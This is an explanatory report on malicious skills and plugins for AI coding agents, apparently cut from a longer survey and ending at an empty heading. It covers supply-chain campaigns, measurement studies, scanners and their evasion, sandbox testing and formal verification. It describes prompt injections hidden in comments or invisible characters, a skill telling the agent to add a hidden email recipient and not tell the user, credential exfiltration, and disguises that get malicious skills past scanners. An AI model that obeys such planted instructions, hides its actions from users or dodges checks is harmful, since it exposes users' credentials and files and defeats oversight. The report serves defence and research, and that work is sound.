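The security company AIR demonstrated this in June 2026. Hoppe (2026) recounts in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* that AIR built a harmless-looking skill, got it into popular marketplaces and advertised it. After the skill had passed every check, AIR replaced the content behind a link in it. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that these checks included scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA.

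AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents. Hoppe found the submission, the review and the file on GitHub, which supports AIR's account of how the skill got in. But these records don't show how many agents used it, so the figure depends on AIR's own claim. The figure also isn't a count of victims, because the skill was a demonstration by a company that sells security products.

Criminals have also used later changes to make skills malicious. In August 2026 the security company Zenity reported on copied skills on Skills.sh. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, attackers cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads.

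The 1.7 million figure is the total downloads of all the copies, which is much harder to interpret than a number of users. Someone who installs three copies counts three times, and a company's test system may download a skill again every night. Some people may also have downloaded a copy while it was still harmless and never updated it. The campaign clearly had a wide reach, but the number of people who lost credentials could be far lower.

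The usual protection against later changes is to pin a skill or plugin, so that the agent always installs the exact version that someone reviewed. Pinning only works if the agent checks that the files it receives match that version. In September 2026 AIR disclosed a flaw called Plugin4Shell in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, explains that these agents requested the reviewed version of a plugin but never made this check. The disclosure shows that an attack was possible, but it is not evidence that one took place.

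### Cases since October 2026

The most recent large campaign is TrojanPony, which AIR says began in July. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* reports that the attackers copy well-known skills and plugins for coding agents and add words such as "improved" to their names. The copies mostly do what users expect, but on Windows they also install a program that steals passwords. To avoid suspicion, the copies start a genuine, digitally signed program, which then loads the attackers' code.

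On 26 November AIR counted 487 public repositories containing the malware. Hundreds held copied skills, but the total also includes infected AI applications and a fake version of a computer game. Another 20 belonged to a developer whose access token the attackers had stolen, so a skill from a familiar publisher may still be unsafe.

Some attackers also try to hide instructions from the people who review skills. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on 35,878 submitted skills. An attacker can, for example, put an instruction in a comment or write it in invisible characters, where the model can read it but a person looking at the formatted page won't see it.

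### What 157 malicious skills contained

These cases show what attackers can do, but security companies choose which ones to publicise. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, looked more systematically. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two registries, SkillsMP and skills.rest, and narrowed them down in three steps:

1. Automatic checks for suspicious text and code flagged 4,287 skills.
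2. The researchers ran these in isolated environments containing fake passwords and keys. In 762 cases they saw suspicious behaviour, such as a skill sending the fake keys to an outside server.
3. Two researchers examined the 762 skills separately and confirmed 157 as malicious.

The most common attack used a command to download and run a program from elsewhere. Of the 157 skills, 110 did this without trying to override the agent's instructions, and many also collected credentials. Another 16 tried to override the instructions without downloading a program, and eight did both. One skill contained instructions to add a hidden recipient to every email and not to mention this to the user. Another copied a genuine skill for making slides and added three lines that caused the agent to upload the user's files.

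The 157 skills contained 632 "vulnerabilities", the study's term for separate uses of an attack technique. Of these, 532 (84.2%) were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in scripts, so a check that covers only scripts would miss most of them. The study classes only 209 of the 632 as attacks through instructions, which mislead the agent with prose, so most of those in SKILL.md must have been something else, such as download commands.

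One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills. Each skill impersonated a different brand and included the same word-for-word promise that the user's credentials would not leave the computer. These skills account for 370 of the 632 vulnerabilities, so they strongly influence all the averages. Even if all 370 were in SKILL.md, 62% of the other publishers' vulnerabilities would be there too, so the finding about SKILL.md doesn't depend on this one attacker, although the exact percentage does.

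The 157 confirmed skills make up 0.16% of the collection, which Liu and colleagues call a lower bound. To see what they had missed, they examined 413 of the 4,130 flagged but unconfirmed skills and found that about 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session to work. If that rate held for all 4,130, it would add about 80 skills and raise the share to 0.24%.

A much larger group, 93.2% of those examined, had code or instructions that never became active during the 60-second test. The study doesn't establish how many of these were malicious, so the true share in these two registries could be anywhere from 0.16% to about 4%, if all of them were. It is more likely to be near the bottom of that range, because the automatic checks also flag many legitimate tools.

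### Leaked credentials

A skill that isn't malicious can also leak a password or key. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from SkillsMP in February 2026. They ran the suspicious ones in Claude Code with fake credentials, both normally and with hostile text in the material the skills had to read. They confirmed leaks in 520 skills (3.1%). Of these, 437 leaked credentials through carelessness and the other 83 were malicious.

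Of the 1,371 issues in the careless skills, 1,007 came from leftover debugging output and similar exposures. Developers often have a script print values while they look for errors, and some forget to remove these lines. In a normal program, only the person at the computer sees the output, but an agent's harness puts it into the model's context, where an attacker can extract it with a later prompt injection. For example, if `post-to-ledger` printed the ledger password, a hostile instruction in the next receipt could make the agent reveal it.

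Another 107 skills had credentials written directly into their files, where anyone who downloads a skill can read them. The change histories of about 72% of these skills mentioned AI coding assistants. This doesn't show that the assistants caused the leaks, because the study gives no comparable figure for skills without leaks.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, confirmed 22 skills on ClawHub that print a real secret and estimated that about 125 more do so. Together these would be 0.3% of the registry, compared with 2.1% of the SkillsMP sample. The gap may reflect a real difference between the registries, a difference in methods, or both. Chen and colleagues ran the skills, which can reveal secrets that only appear during use, while Li and colleagues read the code.

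### Unintended flaws in libraries and scripts

Li and colleagues examined all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 for unintentional security flaws. Many skills don't declare the libraries they use, but the researchers could determine exact library versions for 3,128. Of these, 1,555 (about half) used a version with a publicly known flaw.

Of the affected skills, 78.3% had at least one library flaw that was public before the author published the skill. In npm, most such flaws become public after a developer has included the library. Six months later, 88.7% of the known flaws in the skills were still there. Authors had removed only 1.7% by upgrading or dropping the library, although over half of the affected skills had received some other update.

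Most of these flaws are in parts of a library that the skill never uses, so the risk is lower than it sounds. The researchers found only 47 skills in which input from the agent could reach the flawed function. They tested 14 flawed libraries and couldn't exploit any of them.

Flaws in the skills' own scripts are rarer but more dangerous. Automatic checks flagged 848 skills, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 315 could run an attacker's commands if the agent passed them hostile text. They tried to exploit 22 of these flaws directly and succeeded with 21.

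They then tested whether an agent would pass on hostile text. For example, a forged receipt might have a command in place of the currency name, and an agent might copy it into the line that starts the conversion script. In 97 of 200 tests with flagged skills, the agent passed on such text and the attacker's command ran. In 95 of these cases, the command ran in the agent's own shell before the skill started, so even a flawless script would not have prevented it.

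When the researchers had the agent start scripts directly, without a shell, the attack worked on only 10 of the 97 skills. Harness developers can therefore prevent most of these attacks without changing the skills. The main tests used GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, so newer models may be harder to fool. In a small trial, the larger GPT-4o refused text that was recognisably code but still passed on values that looked ordinary.

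### Why the estimates differ so much

The table shows the main published figures for malicious or suspicious skills. The highest is from the security company Bitdefender, as reported by Unit 42.

| Source | Registry and date (2026) | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | SkillsMP and skills.rest, January | Confirmed malicious | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) |
| Chen and colleagues | SkillsMP, February | Confirmed malicious, with a credential leak | 83 of 17,022 (0.49%) |
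| Liu and colleagues | SkillsMP and skills.rest, January | Flagged by automatic checks | 4,287 of 98,380 (4.4%) |
| Koi | ClawHub, mid-February | Malicious in Koi's judgment | 824 of over 10,700 (7.7%) |
| Koi | ClawHub, early February | Malicious in Koi's judgment | 341 of 2,857 (11.9%) |
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | ClawHub, first weeks | Malicious in Bitdefender's judgment | about 17% |

Part of the difference arises because ClawHub accepts direct uploads, while SkillsMP and skills.rest mostly index skills on GitHub. An attacker could therefore fill ClawHub with hundreds of near-identical skills within days. Without the ClawHavoc campaign, Koi's first count would have been 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%, which is close to the figure for the other registries. The high percentages mostly reflect one determined group's uploads to a small registry with few checks.

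A percentage from February 2026 is also weak evidence of the risk of downloading a skill from ClawHub today. Koi's figure fell by a third in about two weeks as ClawHub grew, and the registry has since added scanning and removed skills.

Researchers also set different standards of proof. A flag only means that a skill looks suspicious, as legitimate security testing tools often do. Liu and colleagues confirmed fewer than 4% of the skills they had flagged. They cite two even higher flag rates from other work. A Cisco scanner rated 10.7% of skills as critical, and an earlier study found risky patterns in 26.1%. These figures don't estimate how many skills are malicious. But a strict test misses attacks that stay inactive while someone is watching.

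Estimates also differ because studies define "malicious" differently. Unit 42 would count `money-radar` as malicious, but someone looking only for malware or stolen credentials would leave it out. Even two studies of SkillsMP with several authors in common found different shares of malicious skills, 0.19% in January and 0.49% in February. The registry had changed between the studies, and the later one tested the skills for longer and with a real agent.

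The estimates imply very different risks for users. Someone who picked 20 skills at random would have a 3% chance of getting at least one malicious skill if 0.16% of skills were malicious, but a 92% chance if 11.9% were. People actually choose skills by name, rank and recommendation, all of which attackers try to influence, so the share of listings that are malicious is a poor guide to the share of installations that are. No reliable count of victims exists for any of these campaigns.

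### What registries changed and what removal leaves behind

ClawHub first responded to ClawHavoc by adding a button for reporting skills. It hides a skill after more than three users have reported it. The registry then added two scanners, VirusTotal and ClawScan, and began blocking downloads of skills they identify as malicious. In June it also announced a partnership with NVIDIA that includes documenting what each skill does.

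Registries have usually acted on reports from researchers. OpenClaw deleted the five skills that Unit 42 reported and banned the accounts behind them. SkillsMP responded to Chen and colleagues within 48 hours and removed all 83 malicious skills. All 157 skills from the earlier study are gone from the registries too, though some may have lost only their index entry. Removing that entry doesn't delete an original hosted on GitHub.

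Skills with unintended flaws stay available longer. Li and colleagues confirmed a security problem in 381 skills on ClawHub, and 83% of these were still listed six months later. Together they had over 529,000 downloads, although automatic copying by other sites inflates this number.

Taking a skill down prevents new installations from that registry, but several things remain:

- **Installed copies.** A skill's folder still works on a user's computer after the registry has removed the listing. Users or their companies have to find and delete it. Koi offers a tool that compares installed skills with its list of malicious ones.
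- **Copies in other repositories.** Chen and colleagues found that credentials which authors had removed from 107 repositories were still present in more than 50 copies made by other people. One malicious program had spread to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names.
- **Installed malware.** Some ClawHavoc skills set up a scheduled task that continued to contact the attackers after the user had deleted the skill. TrojanPony also creates tasks that survive a restart.
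- **Stolen credentials.** An attacker who has copied a password can use it until someone changes it.

Users who have run an infected skill therefore need to do more than delete its folder. For TrojanPony, AIR recommends reinstalling the computer and changing all important passwords and access tokens from a different, clean device. After an attack through `convert-currency`, the company would also have to replace the ledger credentials and check the accounts for unauthorised entries.

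## Can scanners and test runs recognise a malicious skill?

Registries, companies and users can check a skill before installation by examining its files or running it in an isolated environment. In published tests, the best methods find about nine in ten malicious skills, but also flag 2% to 23% of harmless ones. Because malicious skills are rare, even a good scanner may raise more false alarms than true ones. Attackers can also disguise a skill's files or change what the skill does after the check.

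Malicious skills are hard to recognise because whether an action is harmful usually depends on what the skill is for. `post-to-ledger` has to read the ledger password and send it to the accounting system, but `convert-currency` doesn't need the password at all. A backup skill must copy the user's files to another computer, and a skill for testing security must contain attack commands. A scanner that ignores a skill's purpose must either flag legitimate skills like these or miss real attacks.

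The evidence can also be spread over several files. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for diagnosing connection problems in which each file looks plausible on its own. Its SKILL.md contains instructions to collect diagnostic files. A settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to the collection and names a server, and a script sends everything there.

Two figures describe how well a scanner works. The detection rate is the share of malicious skills it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills it flags. A scanner that flagged every skill would score 100% on both.

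### Pattern rules

The fastest scanners search a skill's files for suspicious patterns. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, combined five tests. They look for dangerous commands, text that resembles encrypted data, sensitive data that a script reads and sends out, unusual combinations of software libraries, and behaviour that the skill's description doesn't mention. The total score is

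S = w<sub>1</sub>s<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>5</sub>s<sub>5</sub> + bonus,

where s<sub>i</sub> is the result of test i and w<sub>i</sub> its weight. The test for data being sent out has the largest weight, because harmless skills rarely read a secret, transform it and send it somewhere. The bonus adds 5 or 10 points if several tests find something. The scanner flags any skill with at least 25 of 100 points.

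Chen and colleagues tried it on 2,000 harmless skills and 266 malicious samples, most of which they made by inserting attacks into real skills. It detected 62.4% of the malicious samples, and 63.4% of its alarms were true. That implies about 96 false alarms, or a false-positive rate of 4.8%. In cross-validation, 89.4% of alarms were true at nearly the same detection rate, so the number of false alarms to expect is uncertain. The samples covered 16 types of attack, including these:

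| Type of attack | Samples | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data out | 28 | 93% |
| Dangerous command in plain text | 29 | 83% |
| Backdoor that persists on the computer | 11 | 64% |
| Prompt injection | 12 | 42% |
| Running a script from elsewhere | 29 | 28% |
| Destroying the user's files | 11 | 0% |

Rules work well when an attack leaves distinctive traces in the code. But a script that deletes a user's projects uses the same commands as one that clears out temporary files, so the scanner missed all 11 samples of that kind. Its low detection rate for scripts from elsewhere may matter more in practice, because most of the confirmed malicious skills from SkillsMP and skills.rest used such scripts.

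The scanner can check 142 skills per second. Chen and colleagues ran it on the SKILL.md files of 138,133 public skills, and it flagged 1.75% of them. The skills with the highest scores were mostly legitimate security tools.

### Language models as judges

A language model can read the instructions and scripts together and judge whether they fit the skill's purpose. VirusTotal (2026), for example, uses Gemini 3 Flash to read a whole OpenClaw skill and summarise what it really does, such as downloading outside code or reading sensitive data.

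The largest comparison of such scanners is by Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*. They collected 3,944 malicious skills: 703 from real attacks, 27 from the test suites of existing scanners, and 3,214 generated by a language model. They ran each generated skill in a sandbox and kept it only if the run showed evidence of the attack. For comparison, they used 4,000 of the most-downloaded skills on ClawHub, which they treated as harmless. The table shows 6 of the 12 scanner configurations.

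| Scanner | Method | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner (full) | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules only | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Many virus scanners | 21.6% | 0.1% |

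The scanners that use a language model found far more of the malicious skills, but they also flagged many skills that install software, run commands or ask for access tokens for legitimate reasons. VirusTotal's false-positive rate probably looks better than it is. ClawHub already blocks skills that VirusTotal identifies as malicious, so few of those could be among the 4,000.

Attacks made only of instructions were harder to detect than attacks in code. AI-Infra-Guard detected 99.2% of attacks in code but 74.8% of prompt injections. It detected only 35.8% of the skills that put biased or false content into an agent's answers, much as `money-radar` did with its paid recommendations. Sentry's scanner was an exception, detecting 97.6% of prompt injections, although the paper's abstract describes the strongest scanner as collapsing on them.

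The ranking also depends on the test set. On the 703 real skills alone, VirusTotal's detection rate rises to 87.9%, while AI-Infra-Guard's falls to 74.0%. Of these skills, 609 delivered malware, and 81% came from just two accounts. VirusTotal found 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware, but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials. A company that chose its scanner based on these real cases would be well protected against a repeat of the same campaigns, but much less protected against other attacks.

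Older security tools don't reliably separate malicious skills from harmless ones. GuardDog, which scans software packages, flagged only 49 of the harmless skills but detected just 15.4% of the malicious ones. Attention Tracker, which looks for prompt injection, flagged every skill in the test. Guo and colleagues also paired package scanners with prompt-injection detectors. When an alarm from either tool was enough to flag a skill, the pairs with the highest detection rates also flagged most harmless skills. When both had to raise one, the pairs either missed most attacks or still produced far too many false alarms. Neither tool in a pair checks whether a skill's code matches its instructions.

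### Combining rules with a model

MalSkills, the system that Wang and colleagues built, looks for connections between a skill's files in three steps:

1. Rules and a language model list the sensitive operations in all the files, such as reading a password or contacting a server. The model also looks for operations that a file describes only in prose.
2. The system links these operations in a graph that shows where data goes. For the diagnostic skill, a path leads from the credentials file to the message that the script sends out.
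3. Fixed patterns and a language model judge whether the linked operations amount to an attack.

Wang and colleagues tested MalSkills on 100 malicious and 100 popular harmless skills from ClawHub. It detected 92% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. Cisco's scanner, using the same language model, detected 96% and wrongly flagged 23%.

They then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Without the model in the third step, the false-positive rate rose to 49% and detection fell to 82%. Without the rules in the first step, detection fell to 27%. The rules are evidently needed to find suspicious operations, and the model to judge them in context. Removing the fixed patterns in the third step made no difference, though they may reduce costs. Results varied widely across four other models, with detection ranging from 70% to 95% and false positives from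 5% to 24%.

### Small models that run locally

A company may not want to send confidential skills to an outside provider. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds a scanner around Gemma 4 E4B, a model small enough to run on the company's own computers. Small models miss much of the evidence in a large package, so fixed rules collect it instead. The model reads SKILL.md and lists what the skill should need. For `convert-currency`, the list might include network access but not passwords. The model then compares the evidence with the list and gives its verdict.

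Ou and colleagues used three test sets, the last of which contains the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious.

| Test set | Malicious skills | Harmless skills | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | 3,944 | 4,000 | 86.9% | 5.1% |
| SkillTrustBench | 2,863 | 1,643 | 96.1% | 5.0% |
| Confirmed real attacks | 157 | 299 | 73.7% | 4.8% |

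Without the list of expected needs, detection on SkillTrustBench fell from 96.1% to 29.2%, because the model then classed nearly everything as harmless. Most of SKILLLITE's remaining errors on the real attacks were also misses, where the harmful action seemed to fit the skill's stated purpose. AI-Infra-Guard, running on the same small model, detected more of the real attacks (87.3%) but flagged 16.7% of the harmless skills and took 94 seconds per skill, compared with 19 for SKILLLITE. The better choice depends on how much harm a missed attack would do compared with the effort of reviewing false alarms.

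### Disguised skills and test runs

All these scanners examine a skill's files, and the attacker decides what the files look like. In *Cloak and Detonate*, a 2026 study from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Ji, Xu and colleagues disguised 1,613 malicious skills from ClawHub without changing what the skills did. With the more effective of two disguises, over 90% of the skills passed each of eight scanners. Because the labels in this collection are noisy, the researchers also tested Cisco's scanner on real malicious skills they had verified. Disguising these skills reduced its detection rate from 98.6% to about 10%.

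A disguise changes how an attack looks, but the attack still has to do something, such as send a password to an outside server. SkillDetonate, the detector that Ji and colleagues propose, therefore runs the skill and watches what happens:

1. An agent uses the skill in a sandbox, while a monitor records activity in files, programs and network connections.
2. If anything tries to read a sensitive file, the monitor supplies a unique marker instead of the contents, so no real secret is at risk.
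3. The monitor follows the marker between files and programs, even if one of them encodes it. If the marker appears in the agent's own text, the monitor can tell which file it came from.
4. If the skill produces new instructions during the run, the agent carries those out too.
5. The monitor raises an alarm if marked data goes to an unapproved server, if the skill writes outside permitted folders, or if it installs a program from an untrusted source.

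The skill's purpose still matters, because someone has to write the lists of approved servers and folders. Unless they approve the accounting system, the monitor will treat an ordinary login by `post-to-ledger` as theft. If one list applies to every skill, approving a file-sharing service for the backup skill also lets a malicious skill send stolen files there.

On a benchmark of 150 synthetic malicious skills, SkillDetonate detected an average of 96.7% across the originals and two disguised versions of them. It detected 89.3% when Ji and colleagues used a disguise that other researchers had developed. On 150 harmless skills, some disguised in the same ways, it raised three false alarms (2%).

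Ji and colleagues also ran 622 of the 703 real malicious skills in MalSkillBench, and SkillDetonate detected 87.3% on average across the same three versions. They left out the other 81 because they couldn't reproduce the attacks in their sandbox. Counting those as missed lowers the rate to about 77%.

Most misses happened because the agent read a harmful instruction but didn't follow it, so there was nothing to observe. Other attacks needed a server or account that the sandbox didn't have, and a few runs exceeded the 15-minute limit.

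Tracking the data mainly prevents false alarms. When Ji and colleagues turned the tracking off, detection stayed at 95.8% but the false-positive rate rose to 16%. Without tracking, a skill that reads a sensitive file and also uses the network looks the same as one that sends the file out.

A run takes about 153 seconds and uses about 14,100 tokens, while Cisco's scanner takes 21 seconds. Guo and colleagues cite over 500 new skills per day on major platforms. One machine testing 500 skills one after another would need about 21 hours, so it could just about keep up.

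### How many alarms are true?

Suppose a registry holds 10,000 skills and 1% of them are malicious. A scanner with a detection rate of 97% and a false-positive rate of 2% would flag 97 of the 100 malicious skills and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 97 of its 295 alarms, about one in three, would be true. In general, the share of true alarms is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)),

where d is the detection rate, f the false-positive rate and p the share of skills that are malicious. If p were 0.16%, the lowest published estimate, only one alarm in 14 would be true.

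The table applies this formula to the other methods, again assuming that 1% of skills are malicious. The rates come from different test sets, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Method | Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillDetonate | 97% | 2% | 33% |
| MalSkills | 92% | 5% | 16% |
| SKILLLITE on MalSkillBench | 86.9% | 5.1% | 15% |
| SkillsMetric | 62.4% | 4.8% | 12% |
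| Sentry Skill Scanner (full) | 98.4% | 23.4% | 4% |

These results depend far more on the false-positive rate than on the detection rate, and the false-positive rate is often uncertain. Three false alarms in 150 are compatible with a true rate of 0.4% to 5.7%, so the share of SkillDetonate's alarms that are correct could be anywhere from 15% to 70%.

A scanner can also raise fewer false alarms on real registries than its benchmark would predict. Wang and colleagues ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 400 (65%) were malicious. The other 220 were false alarms, about 0.15% of the skills scanned. At the benchmark's false-alarm rate of 5%, there would have been about 7,500. The benchmark used popular skills, which may do more suspicious-looking things than the average skill. The scan doesn't show how many malicious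 skills MalSkills missed, because nobody reviewed the unflagged ones.

A registry that automatically removed every flagged skill would still have deleted 220 harmless ones in this case, so a person or a second method has to check the flagged skills. Chen and colleagues suggest running fast rules first and using a language model only for skills with raised scores. This would cut costs by a factor of about 50, but the model would never check the skills that the rules had missed. With a threshold of 25 points, the two together could detect at most 62.4% of the malicious samples. A lower threshold would catch more but also send the model more harmless skills.

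### What a check at installation can't show

Even a perfect check only covers what the skill contains and does at the time of the check. AIR's demonstration skill passed because the page it linked to was still harmless. Ji and colleagues suggest recording a hash of the skill's files during the scan and checking that the files still match it before each use. This detects changes to the skill's own files but not to linked pages, and it also blocks skills that update themselves.

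Other attacks depend on the user's data. Suppose `convert-currency` works correctly except that it sends receipts from one particular company to a competitor. A test run would reveal this only if the test data included a receipt from that company. A skill may also behave differently if it detects that it is in a sandbox. Repeated runs with varied requests and realistic data help, but no number of runs is guaranteed to reveal a hidden behaviour.

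The result also depends on which agent runs the test. Chen and colleagues ran malicious samples with two models in a sandbox that contained fake credentials. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked the credentials in 1 of 150 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12 of 236. The two models ran different samples, so this isn't a fair comparison between them. But a skill may pass if the test agent refuses its harmful instruction, and then do damage in an agent that follows the instruction.

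Continued monitoring avoids several of these problems. A monitor that runs whenever the agent works would cover the user's own agent, the real receipts and the current contents of any linked page. A company could also record what each skill normally does and investigate if `convert-currency` contacts a new server.

Monitoring skills in normal use is harder than monitoring a test run, however. In a sandbox, the monitor can replace the ledger password with a marker, but in normal use `post-to-ledger` needs the real password to log in. False alarms would also interrupt people's work. If a company processes 500 claims a day with four skills each, and 2% of these 2,000 skill uses raise a false alarm, someone has to deal with 40 false alarms a day. None of these studies measured how well monitoring works in normal use, so its error rates there are unknown.

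Timing also matters more in real use than in a test, because an alarm raised after a password has left the computer comes too late to prevent the theft. The monitor has to stop the connection before any data goes out. A rule that blocks connections to all unapproved servers can do this even if no scanner has recognised the skill as malicious.

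## What can be proved or enforced about a skill?

A scanner can misjudge a skill, so proof and enforcement are meant to set limits that hold even if nobody has recognised the skill as malicious. Cryptography can prove who approved a skill's files and that nobody has changed them since. Program analysis can prove some limits on what a skill's scripts do. But no current method can prove how a language model will act on a skill's instructions, so the harness has to limit the model's actions as they happen. These limits must be narrow to help, so they sometimes block useful work.

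### Four meanings of "verified"

The word "verified" can stand for four different claims about a skill:

| Claim | Usual evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Known publisher | Digital signature | Whether the publisher is honest and careful |
| Unchanged content | Hash | Whether the original files were safe |
| Passed tests | Test results | Cases that nobody tested |
| Bounded behaviour | Proof, or a permission check during the run | Harm within the bounds |

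A publisher signs a skill with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature on `convert-currency` shows that someone with the publisher's private key approved exactly these files, though that person may have stolen the key. The signature doesn't show what the skill does. Metere (2026) argues in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* that trusting a skill because it is signed is like assuming that a signed program can't be malware.

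A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents. If a company records the hash of the version of a skill it reviewed, it can later detect even a one-character change. But the hash won't reveal changes to web pages the skill links to or to the model that reads the skill.

Tests give some evidence of how a skill behaves. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (Peilivanidis, 2026) describes Skillware, a framework that requires every skill to include tests that run without a language model. Each skill also has a contract that specifies its inputs and outputs, fixed Python code that performs the task, and instructions on when to use it. The model chooses the skill and supplies the arguments, but it doesn't write the code. The framework can check the arguments against the contract before the code runs.

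The contract for `convert-currency` could require the currency to be exactly three capital letters. A forged receipt with a shell command in place of the currency would then fail the check. Skillware also avoids the agent's shell by calling the Python code directly. Most of the successful attacks in the tests by Li and colleagues went through the shell.

But a valid value can still be wrong, so the contract would accept a misread amount. Peilivanidis defines the tests as a guarantee that the code meets its contract for every valid input. A real test suite tries only some inputs, so passing it is evidence that the code meets the contract, not proof. The contract can also contain rules in plain language, such as "Never transmit private keys". A program can check that this rule is in the file, but that doesn't show the code follows it.

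For payments and other irreversible actions, a Skillware skill can require the call to include `confirmed: true` before it runs. But in the published example, the harness passes the model's arguments straight to the skill, so a model that has followed a hostile instruction could supply the confirmation itself. The safeguard would be much stronger if only the harness could set this field, after a person approves the action.

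### SkillFortify's attacker and its guarantee

In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, Bhardwaj (2026) goes beyond tests and tries to prove limits on a skill before anyone installs it. The resulting tool, SkillFortify, adapts the Dolev–Yao model, which researchers have used since 1983 to analyse security protocols on a network that the attacker controls. SkillFortify applies the model to the supply chain instead of a network. It assumes an attacker who can read, insert, replace or drop any skill on its way to the user, publish skills with false declarations, and change registry entries.

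The attacker can't forge a signature without the key or break out of a correctly built sandbox. Bhardwaj proves that this attacker can do anything any other attacker in the same formal model can do, so a defence that stops this one also stops the others. But SkillFortify doesn't implement signing yet, so it doesn't take advantage of the attacker's inability to forge signatures.

SkillFortify treats a permission as a pair of a resource and an access level. There are eight resources, including files, the network and the shell, and four levels: none, read, write and admin. The tool infers which permissions a skill needs from its contents. A web address implies at least read access to the network, for example, and a shell command implies write access to the shell. It then tests whether

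Cap<sub>I</sub>(s) ⊑ Cap<sub>D</sub>(s),

where Cap<sub>I</sub> stands for the inferred permissions of skill s and Cap<sub>D</sub> for the ones its author declared. The condition holds if no inferred level is higher than the declared level for the same resource. In that case, according to the main theorem, the skill never exceeds its declaration when it runs.

The theorem covers only the operations that SkillFortify extracts from the files. If a script assembles a command from pieces of text or reads a web address from another file, the tool may miss it. Bhardwaj states this limit clearly, but it is serious because an attacker can easily write a script this way on purpose. The theorem also doesn't cover harm that comes from how a model interprets the instructions.

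### Refusing an update

An honest declaration can still ask for too much, so the company also sets a policy A, the set of permissions it allows. SkillFortify accepts version v of skill s only if

Cap(s, v) ⊆ A.

Suppose that `convert-currency` only needs to fetch exchange rates, and the company sets A = {(network, read)}. An update then asks to read the user's home folder as well:

| Version of `convert-currency` | Permissions it needs | Within A? |
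|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | (network, read) | Yes |
| 1.3 | (network, read), (filesystem, read) | No |

SkillFortify rejects version 1.3 because (filesystem, read) isn't in A. It doesn't have to determine whether the update is malicious. If the author had a good reason for the request, the company can change its policy.

The example works only because A allows no file access. SkillFortify's permissions apply to a kind of resource, not a particular folder, so a skill allowed to read the receipts folder can also read the home folder. The same A applies to every skill in an installation. The expense-claims agent needs file access for `read-receipt`, so a shared policy would have to include (filesystem, read), and version 1.3 would pass. To reject version 1.3, the company would have to check `convert-currency` separately under a narrower policy.

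The permission rule is part of a larger calculation that chooses compatible versions of all the skills. SkillFortify gives each version a variable x<sub>s,v</sub>, which is true if the version belongs to the installation, and applies these rules:

- The installation contains at most one version of each skill.
- It contains a suitable version of every skill that the user asked for.
- If it contains a skill, it also contains suitable versions of everything that skill depends on.
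- It contains no two versions that conflict.
- x<sub>s,v</sub> is false whenever Cap(s, v) isn't within A.

A SAT solver then either finds an installation that meets all the rules or establishes that none exists. In the example, it would keep version 1.2. If `post-to-ledger` depended on version 1.3 or later, the solver would find that no permitted installation exists. The solver took a median of 27 milliseconds on generated graphs of 1,000 skills, so speed isn't a problem. A bigger problem is that the Agent Skills format has no fields for dependencies or for permissions of this kind, which the solver needs.

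SkillFortify saves the result in a lockfile, which records the exact version of each skill, a hash of its contents and the policy A. The installer recomputes the hashes and compares them with the lockfile. The coding agents affected by Plugin4Shell did not make this comparison. But a lockfile only protects against later changes. If an attacker has already altered a skill in the registry, the lockfile records the altered version.

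### What the test on 540 skills measured

Bhardwaj generated 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills and ran SkillFortify on all of them. It flagged 250 of the malicious skills (92.6%) and none of the harmless ones. It missed all 8 skills that used the name of a company's private skill, and 4 of the 8 that imitated the name of a popular one, because it had no list of genuine names to compare them with.

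These figures are weak evidence about real registries, because the harmless skills were designed to contain nothing suspicious, while many real ones run commands and contact servers for good reasons. Bhardwaj acknowledges that real skills would be a harder test.

The test also doesn't measure the value of the formal method. Searching for known patterns found all 250 detected skills, and a further analysis of how data moves through a skill found no others. The paper's abstract includes this negative result, but its introduction contradicts it. The theorem concerns whether a skill stays within its declared permissions, so the 250 detections and 20 misses are not evidence for or against it.

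SkillFortify's trust score mixes the four meanings of "verified". It is a weighted average of the publisher's identity (30%), the static analysis (30%), the skill's popularity and age (20%) and its past record (20%). A skill with a critical permission violation but top marks on everything else would still score 0.70. SkillFortify would label it "community verified", as it does all scores from 0.50 up to 0.75, and it labels anything higher "formally verified". A company should therefore check the separate results rather than rely on the label.

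### Verification levels and human approval

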